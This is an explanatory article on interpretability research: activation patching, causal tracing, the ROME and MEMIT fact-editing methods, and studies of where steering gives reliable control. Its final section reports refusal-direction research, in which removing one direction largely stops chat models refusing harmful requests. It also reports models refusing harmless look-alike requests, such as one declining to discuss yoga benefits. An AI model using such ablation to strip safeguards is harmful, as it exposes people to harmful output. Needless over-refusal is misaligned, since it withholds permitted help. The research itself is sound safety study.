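# When locating a behaviour inside a language model gives reliable control over it

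## What does it mean to locate a behaviour in a model and intervene on it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its output. Much of the work on language models has two steps, localization and intervention. Localization means identifying the layers, heads, neurons, features or directions that carry or cause a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request or completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Intervention means changing the model's activations or weights to change what the model does. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers can identify a mechanism, confirm its causal role by experiment, and still lack reliable control over the behaviour.

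### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model common in this kind of research, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then outputs the weighted average of vectors derived from them. The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations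 of the MLP's neurons.

The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running vector for each token, the residual stream. If $h_{\ell}$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}),$$

where $h'_{\ell}$ is the stream after the attention heads have made their addition. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

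Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can delete or swap a single term and let the rest of the computation run as usual. Most localization experiments rely on this. The same structure also makes their results harder to interpret. When several components add much the same information, removing one may change very little.

### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Its individual numbers are rarely informative, because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts and no operation in the residual stream gives individual coordinates a special role. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors in the space of activations. The projection of an activation $x$ on a direction $r$, written $r \cdot x$, measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

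This practice is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept can correspond to a direction in activation space. An activation's projection onto that direction then measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction pushes the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation with known exceptions, since some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces.

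A sparse autoencoder finds directions without researchers having to specify a concept first. It is a small auxiliary network whose first half turns an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second half rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of those numbers. Each learned direction is called a feature, ideally corresponding to one interpretable concept, and researchers name it afterwards by looking at the text that activates it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, put the usual number of features at 16 to 128 times the length of the activation, which for Llama 2 7B would mean between about 65,000 and 524,000. Some features never become active, broad features can absorb narrower ones, and the rebuilt activation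 never exactly matches the original.

### Two ways of locating

The simpler method contrasts averages. A researcher collects prompts that elicit a behaviour and similar prompts that do not, records the activations at one layer and token position, and subtracts one average from the other. This is the difference-in-means:

$$v = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}.$$

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages over the two sets of prompts are (4, 5) and (1, 1). The difference $v$ is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction $r$ = (0.6, 0.8). In practice, researchers repeat this at many layers and positions and keep the vector that works best on some test. The subtraction captures any average difference between the two sets of prompts, not only the behaviour. If all the prompts in the first set are longer, for example, $v$ will partly encode length.

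Activation patching tests causes. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in".
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component with its stored value from the clean run.

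If the patched run outputs "Paris", that component matters for the answer. Repeating the patched run for every component gives a map of which ones matter.

The quantity on this map is an indirect effect, a notion from causal statistics. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which treated the components of language models this way, illustrates it with a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, and the aspirin also acts on their disease. The part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin is its indirect effect. In a language model, the change of prompt plays the part of the drug and a head or neuron that of the aspirin. For a component $c$ and an output metric $M$,

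$$\mathrm{IE}(c) = M(\text{output with } c \text{ replaced}) - M(\text{output without the replacement}).$$

A common metric is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Say it is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The indirect effect is then 1 − (−2) = 3. The whole gap between clean and corrupted is 6, so this component restores half of it. (Some researchers work in the opposite direction and put a corrupted activation into a clean run, in which case an important component lowers the metric.)

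A patching map depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. The researcher can swap the subject for another or, as in causal tracing, add random noise to the subject's vectors. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The effect of the MLPs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with swapped subjects. Across several settings, the peaks were two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that ordinary text never produces, and they recommend swapping, though swapping gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model. A single patching map is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located in one narrow place.

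### Ways of intervening

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts, which removes whatever is specific to the current prompt but keeps the output at a size to which later layers are accustomed. A finer version removes one direction and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

$$x' = x - (r \cdot x)\, r.$$

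With $x$ = (2, 1) and $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), the projection of $x$ on $r$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2$r$ = (1.2, 1.6) from $x$ leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose projection on $r$ is zero.

Steering instead adds a multiple of a vector to the activation: $x' = x + \alpha r$. A negative $\alpha$ shifts the activation in the opposite direction, which is easy to confuse with removal. Subtracting a fixed vector shifts every activation by the same amount, even if it had no component along $r$, whereas removal subtracts each activation's own component along $r$.

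| Intervention | Operation | Result for x = (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | replace x with zeros | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | replace x with its average, say (1, 3) | (1, 3) |
| Removing a direction | subtract the projection on r | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Steering with α = 3 | add 3r | (3.8, 3.4) |

These operations work only while the researcher applies them to the running model. Changing weights alters the model itself. Usually the researcher picks a small set of weights, such as one MLP matrix, and optimises them for the new behaviour while penalising changes to other behaviour. Zhang and colleagues rate this as the strongest and most lasting form of control. It also takes the most resources, and they think it depends on picking the right weights.

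### When control counts as reliable

Reliable control requires more than one striking demonstration. The intervention must change the target behaviour and leave the model's other abilities intact. The change must carry over to new inputs, formats and models, and a random intervention of the same size must not produce it.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) shows how to check most of this in one experiment. Raj steered four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with difference-in-means vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Raj computed the vectors from one set of examples and used a second set to choose the layer. Raj then chose the steering strength that changed the behaviour most while keeping score drops on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a set limit, fixed every setting, and tested on fresh examples.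 The gains on the fresh examples closely tracked those on the selection data (rank correlation 0.945).

Protecting other abilities proved harder. With an allowed loss of 1 percentage point per benchmark, only 37.5% of the frozen interventions both changed the behaviour and stayed within that limit on fresh questions. The share was 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5 points. Some of the failures at 1 point are probably due to noise, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit. If 5% of 1,500 answers flip, equally often in each direction, that lower end is about one point below zero even with no real loss. But noise in this test does not explain why some interventions that passed still damaged abilities outside the three benchmarks.

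Steering a model often has side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found that steering one often changed many. Similarity between the steering directions explained at most 23% of this coupling, so researchers can't rule out side effects by checking that two directions are nearly perpendicular. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma models. No activation steering method brought out the target concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects.

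Interventions transfer fairly well to new inputs overall, but unevenly. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that vectors that worked on the original prompts mostly kept working when the prompts changed, though less well on average. When Yang and colleagues moved from English prompts to other languages, the target effect often survived, but fluency and relevance got worse. Raj found inconsistent transfer from multiple-choice questions to free writing. Results can also vary widely between models. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used one recipe to build a new vector in each of six models. On the task of naming a word's broader category, the recipe's accuracy ranged from 8.5% in one model to 90.2% in another.

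The fourth condition is needed because any large enough intervention changes a model's output. Raj compared each vector with random vectors of the same length and with vectors built after shuffling the labels on the examples. The real vectors did much better. Without such a comparison, a drop in refusals might mean only that the model has stopped producing sensible answers.

### Three claims about a site

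A paper that reports locating a behaviour in a model may claim that the site carries information about the behaviour, that intervening there can control the behaviour, or that it is the best place to intervene for control. Papers often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, located a distinction inside Gemma 3 4B but could not use it to reliably control the model's choices. People take different risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have settled, and the paper tested whether the model represents this difference. A difference-in-means direction at layer 18, built from 756 pairs of prompts, separated paper outcomes from settled ones on held-out prompts. Walsh and Barkett then steered along this direction while the model chose a wager and a level of risk. The median change was zero at every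 steering strength. The average wager rose by about 12 francs when they steered one way and by about 7 when they steered equally hard the other way, although effective steering would have raised it in one case and lowered it in the other. They steered at only one layer and one token position, and roughly a quarter of the answers were unusable, so the result is evidence against control at this site but does not rule it out at others.

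Steering can also work when a reading tool can't find the answer inside the model. Nadaf built mean-difference vectors for 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or past tense, and tested whether the logit lens could read the correct answer in the unsteered model. The logit lens applies the model's final matrix to the activations of earlier layers. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked although the lens found the answer at no layer. In 3, the lens found the answer but steering failed. Nadaf counted any accuracy above 10% as success, which is a low bar. A more flexible decoder recovered the answer in 5 of the 10, so the lens was sometimes too simple to find information that was there.

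Nadaf's results also bear on the third claim. Steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. Choosing the layer by readability would have put the intervention more than 20 layers too late. To show that a site is the best place for control, a researcher has to run the same intervention at the other candidate sites and compare the results. Hase and colleagues did this for facts in 2023. According to *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), they found that causal tracing did not predict where edits to the weights succeed.

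## Why did locating a fact fail to show where to edit it?

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" must store that fact somewhere in its weights. In 2022, two papers traced facts like this one to particular layers and edited them there. The edits mostly worked, and the tracing seemed to be the reason. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then checked, one fact at a time, whether tracing shows where to edit.

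### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, the form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to its subject. In a trace of "The Space Needle is in the city of" by Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 with noise on the tokens that spell "The Space Needle". The researcher then keeps the noise, restores the clean activation at one token and one layer at a time, and measures how much of the lost probability comes back:

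$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A single MLP adds little to the residual stream, so researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of five or ten adjacent layers at once.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. MLPs had a much larger effect at that token than attention (peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points). A second site appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer there.

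From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that as the model processes the end of "Space Needle", the MLPs in the middle layers look up what it has learned about the Space Needle and add it to the residual stream. They inferred that attention heads in later layers then copy the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### ROME and MEMIT

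To test this account, they built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only the second matrix of the MLP in one layer. ROME treats this matrix, $W$, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key is the vector of neuron activations that enters the matrix, and a value is the vector that comes out. ROME takes three steps to make the model place the Space Needle in Paris.

The researcher first computes a key $k_*$ for the Space Needle by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of its name over several texts that end with it. The next step is to find a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. Gradient descent finds this vector, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower does not turn into some other kind of thing. The last step writes the pair into the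 matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarises how keys vary across Wikipedia text. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column vector and one row vector. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the change disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

In a toy case with two-dimensional vectors, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, $k_*$ = (1, 0) and $v_*$ = (3, 1). The edited matrix maps (1, 0) to (3, 1) and still maps (0, 1) to itself. But it maps (1, 1) to (3, 2), so the edit also changes the output for a subject whose key resembles the Space Needle's.

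Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false facts with rephrased prompts and prompts about similar subjects. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of the rephrasings. For similar subjects, the true answer was still more probable on 75.4% of prompts, compared with 78.1% before editing. After ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, that figure was only 40.4%. Averaged over facts, edits generalised best at layer 18, within the range of layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where facts are stored.

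MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed for editing many facts at once, spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, they used layers 3 to 8. For each fact, MEMIT finds the activation $z$ at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then closes the gap between $z$ and the current activation $h$ one layer at a time, with layer $\ell$ contributing

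$$r_\ell = \frac{z - h}{8 - \ell + 1}.$$

Layer 3 closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 closes the rest. After 10,000 edits with true facts, GPT-J gave the right answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. In the same study, after 10,000 successive ROME edits, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited prompts and 0.9% on unrelated facts.

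### Comparing tracing and editing fact by fact

Averaged over many facts, the layers with the largest tracing effects can also be the layers where edits work best, even if tracing doesn't help choose the layer to edit for any particular fact. So Hase and colleagues took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and computed the tracing effect for each fact at each layer. They edited each fact separately at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. If the Space Needle's location traced to layer 17, an edit there should work better than an edit at a layer with little tracing effect.

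They scored each edit in three ways, all scaled so that 1 is the best result:

| Score | Test prompt | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | "The Space Needle is in the city of" | "Paris" becomes certain |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words | "Paris" becomes certain |
| Neighbourhood | The same question about another Seattle landmark | The probability of "Paris" does not change |

The rewrite score, their main measure, is the rise in the probability of "Paris" as a share of the largest possible rise:

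$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Paris}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}.$$

The paraphrase score applies the same formula to rewordings. The neighbourhood score is 1 minus the ratio of the change in probability to the largest possible change.

ROME edited facts successfully at nearly every layer tested in GPT-J, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6, its default, and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Yet tracing located many facts far from layer 6, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect there were, if anything, slightly harder to edit. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero.

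Hase and colleagues then tested how well the choice of layer to edit and the tracing results each predicted the rewrite score. They used $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that a regression accounts for. The choice of layer alone gave an $R^2$ of 0.947, tracing alone gave 0.016, and the two together gave 0.948. Adding a fact's own trace to the choice of layer therefore accounted for a further 0.1 percentage points of the variation.

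When edits succeed almost everywhere, tracing has little variation to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between layer 28 and the other layers. But the result does not depend on this high success rate. Paraphrase scores varied much more within a layer, yet adding tracing raised the $R^2$ only from 0.279 with layer choice alone to 0.303. The conclusion also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead of restoring them.

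### Four attempts to recover the link

Tracing and editing may have failed to match only because tracing restores a true answer on a noisy prompt, while editing installs a false answer on a clean one. To test this, Hase and colleagues designed four other editing problems, each of which removes some of the difference between the two tasks. They ran each problem with ROME, MEMIT over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five.

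| Editing problem | Aim for the Space Needle | Most that tracing added to R² |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original test) | Make "Paris" more probable | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Seattle" less probable | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Seattle" more probable | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Seattle" more probable when the subject is noisy | 0.032 |

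Tracing reversal tests whether the choice of new answer causes the mismatch between tracing and editing. It replaces an arbitrary target such as "Paris" with the answer the model itself produces when the subject is corrupted. Tracing still predicted very little about where to edit, so the choice of target does not explain the mismatch.

Tracing added at most 0.3 percentage points even for fact erasure, where location ought to matter most. One might insert a new fact anywhere, but removing an old one seems to require finding it. The erasure test used 489 facts, because Hase and colleagues left out facts whose probability was already too low to erase. Fact amplification, which has the opposite aim, gave similarly weak results, so it does not matter whether the edit raises or lowers the probability of the true answer.

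Fact forcing uses the same noisy input as tracing and has the same goal, so it is the edit that tracing should be best able to guide, although it has no practical use. With fine-tuning, fact forcing did tend to work better at layers with larger tracing effects, which suggests that the noise in the input accounts for some of the mismatch between tracing and editing. But the gain from tracing was only about 3 percentage points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

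A ceiling effect can't explain these results either. For fact forcing with ROME, the choice of layer explained only 42% of the variation. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added only 0.3 percentage points.

### Why the trace did not help

Hase and colleagues argue that tracing measures where a running model carries information about the Space Needle, which may not be where a change to the weights would best alter the output.

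Hase and colleagues also suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at layer 6 may outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute about Seattle. If this is true, where a fact was originally stored does little to limit where it can be overwritten. Meng and colleagues had made a similar conjecture a year earlier. Hase and colleagues did not test the hypothesis, and they point out that it is hard to square with the great damage done by swapping a transformer's layers, since that damage implies that where information enters the stream ought to matter.

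The trace may also be unreliable at locating facts, since rewording the prompt can change the layer it identifies. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such edits, traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 with the wording "is located in downtown" and to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three wordings of a fact about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These are only a few examples, but such shifts are a problem for a method that uses the trace to choose one layer to edit.

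Tracing still pointed to MLPs and to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. But using a fact's trace to choose which layer to edit failed. Hase and colleagues limit their claim to short English prompts about simple relations, two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and methods that locate and edit whole layers. The results might differ for other kinds of knowledge, larger models or finer-grained methods.

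*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules, such as those expressed by formulas, in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions traced mainly to layers 2 to 4, while particular instances of the rules traced to layers 13 to 15. The paper uses these ranges to edit the forms separately. This is a coarser use of tracing than picking a layer for each fact, because it distinguishes broad types of knowledge.

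Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a refined version of ROME to edit every fact at every layer, across three models and five datasets. They compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best on average. The differences were mostly small, and in 5 of the 15 cases they were not statistically significant. The single layer did worst on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies, with 82.6% rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL and 85.4% in Gemma 3 12B. In both models, using that one layer for every fact still worked better than choosing layers by causal tracing, which gave 68.9% and 68.2%.

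*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) extended the comparison to models that fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with those identified by causal tracing but did not quite match them, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring edits directly. The editing method *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing, selecting the seven adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect in each model.

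### How factual edits fare under harder tests

A high rewrite score means that the model gives the new answer to one prompt, but changing a fact should also change the answers to related prompts. If the Space Needle were in Paris, it would also be in France and would no longer be a Seattle landmark. Even Meng and colleagues noted that ROME works in one direction only, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark.

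In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) measured such knock-on effects. They tested whether an edit carried over to facts that follow from it, to questions that combine the edited fact with another, and to other names for the subject. They also checked whether the edit left the subject's other properties unchanged. To isolate these effects, they counted only successful edits and only questions the model could answer before the edit.

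Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66% for ROME, MEMIT and a third method across models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. The methods did well when a question used another name for the subject (at least 86.8% everywhere), but often did poorly on logical consequences of the new fact. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, about which a model has more related facts to update. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", beat ROME by 29 points in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) found the same weakness in ROME and in constrained fine-tuning, using newer test questions.

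Another problem is how researchers had measured success. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to correct Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to questions it had got wrong. Across the six methods, the edited model answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly, whereas earlier work had reported about 96%. ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, while two methods that store edits in added components lowered the average.

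Most of the gap came from two testing practices. Researchers had fed the model the correct answer word by word, so after a mistake it could continue as if it had made none. They had also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. Without the cut-off, models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, removing the cut-off lowered ROME's success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%.

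CounterFact is an easier test. By Park and Jo's count, about 98% of its target answers are a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary, so there is rarely an earlier part of the answer to feed to the model. When Yang and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact under realistic conditions, it still succeeded in 84% to 88% of edits in three models. The successful edits in the 2023 comparison were therefore probably real, but easy. In the masked diffusion models that Park and Jo studied, editing got much worse as answers grew longer, even at the best layers. They recovered most of the loss by changing how they optimised the edit, without changing its location.

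Making many edits in sequence causes more serious damage. After 1,000 single edits, Yang and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.1% for ROME and at most 0.2% for MEMIT. MEMIT did better when it made all the changes in one batch, as its designers intended, but no method they tested in batches reached 30%.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) repeated such tests on newer models and methods. AlphaEdit, a later method that constrains its updates to protect existing knowledge, performed best among the methods that change weights. After a long sequence of edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it produced the new answer 69.5% of the time but answered only 8.6% of questions that required reasoning from the new fact. A system that leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the updated facts as text beat every weight-editing method,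 but answered more slowly.

Ren and colleagues trace the damage to directions in which a model's activations hardly vary. If an edit shifts activations by $c_k$ along direction $k$, its size relative to normal variation is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of activations along that direction over $n$ inputs. When $\sigma_k$ is tiny, even a small shift is large by comparison, and repeated edits can add up. Across a sequence of edits, larger values went with worse results for ROME and MEMIT, but they did not significantly predict AlphaEdit's. Ren and colleagues present the account as a hypothesis that others can test.

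Edits can also fail in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a single ROME edit produced the new answer in only 36% of cases. Ren and colleagues found that an edited model could start with the right token and then reason back to the old fact.

Locating a fact can fail to show where to edit it because editing does not erase the old fact, according to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026). The edited model's attention is too focused on the edit, which keeps the original fact out of its answers. Switching off a small set of weights brought back original answers, including for facts not used to choose those weights. An edited model that puts the Space Needle in Paris may therefore still contain the information that it is in Seattle, which would also explain why the change rarely spreads to related facts.

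## How far does a single direction control refusal?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) examines refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests.

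Adding this direction to the models' activations made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests.

### Choosing the direction by its effect

The subtraction gives a different vector for each layer and each token that the chat format inserts between the request and the reply. Arditi and colleagues tested each vector on a separate set of requests. They measured how well removing it prevented refusals, how well adding it caused them, and how much it otherwise changed the model's output. Then they kept the most effective one.

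Locating the direction and intervening on it were therefore one procedure. For facts, causal tracing first identified locations in the model, and Hase and colleagues could then test whether edits worked better there. Arditi and colleagues had no separately identified location to test. Their direction also worked on requests they had not used to choose it, so the result is not an accident of selection. But we can't tell from this whether anyone could have found the direction without trying the intervention. They describe their work as "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find such directions.

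Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, came closer to locating refusal first and intervening afterwards. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the layers where projections onto the direction best separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones. Removing the direction they found at one of these layers prevented most refusals, but their main test used only that layer's direction, so it can't show whether better separation means better control.

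### Side effects

Arditi and colleagues checked what else changed when they removed the direction. In the largest model of each of the five families they studied, scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC) and school mathematics (GSM8K) rose or fell by at most 1.5 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

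Removing a refusal direction can lower a model's TruthfulQA score, and part of this loss probably comes from how the direction was found. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for a direction that controls refusal and has little effect on replies to harmless requests. Across seven models, removing the difference-in-means direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 3.0 to 8.3 points, while removing the optimised direction lowered them by 1.8 to 4.4. The difference-in-means direction therefore seems to capture something besides refusal.

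### Reducing mistaken refusals

Models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these mistaken refusals and keep the correct ones. They computed a second difference-in-means vector, $w$, from look-alike requests and ordinary harmless ones. Removing $w$ unmodified made Llama 2 7B Chat answer all the look-alike requests in their test, but also comply with 46% of the harmful ones. The vector $w$ overlapped too much with $v$, the vector for correct refusals.

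Wang and colleagues therefore took the overlap out first. With $v$ scaled to length 1,

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(v \cdot w)\,v.$$

Suppose $v$ = (1, 0) and $w$ = (0.6, 0.8). With $\lambda$ = 1, the new vector is (0, 0.8), which is perpendicular to $v$. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, it is (0.3, 0.8) and keeps half of the overlap. As before, they chose the final vector from many candidates by its effect. Removing the fully corrected vector had these results:

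| Model | Look-alike requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% |

Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to about five more requests out of 128. Its accuracy on MMLU and ARC changed by about one point at most. Adding the vector for correct refusals back in to make the model safer did lower general scores, so Wang and colleagues recommend removing a vector rather than adding one.

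Lowering $\lambda$ makes a model more permissive. At $\lambda$ = 1, Llama 2 7B refused to explain how to cut the heads off fish for cooking. At 0.8, it offered to help but warned that this could harm the fish's health, and at 0.6 it gave plain instructions. Lowering $\lambda$ also makes models comply with more harmful requests, though the size of the increase varies by model.

The benefit carried over unevenly to other collections of harmless requests. Llama 2 7B went from answering 13.6% to 42.4% of the requests in one collection, and from 59% to 65% in another. Maskey and colleagues offer a possible reason from their study of mistaken refusals in tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis, where a model may decline to classify the tone of "How to kill a person?" The average direction for these refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for correct refusals (1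 means identical and 0 means perpendicular). It also varied from task to task. Removing the general refusal direction suppressed correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Steering designed for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and did less damage to the correct ones.

### Refusing only under set conditions

Adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse nearly everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, added a switch:

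$$h' = h + f(h)\,\alpha v.$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the refusal vector and $\alpha$ is its strength. $f(h)$ is 1 or 0, depending on how closely $h$ lines up with a second vector, the condition vector. This vector might represent harmful requests in general or one topic, such as legal advice.

Lee and colleagues obtained $v$ differently from Arditi and colleagues. They attached the opening of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me") to the same harmless instructions, and took the main axis of variation between the two sets of activations as $v$. Because the instructions were identical, the contrast could not reflect how harmful they were. They chose the layers and strength for $v$ by trying different values. For the condition vector, they chose the layer and threshold that best separated two sets of training prompts. Separation is the right test for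 the condition vector because it only has to carry information about the request, whereas $v$ has to change what the model does.

The steering method was tested on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. With steering, Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% of harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% of harmless ones. Hermes 2 Pro's refusals rose from 19.3% to 83.3% of harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% of harmless ones. For comparison, Llama 2 13B Chat, whose developers had trained it heavily to refuse, refused 88.4% of harmful requests and 3.0% of harmless ones without steering.

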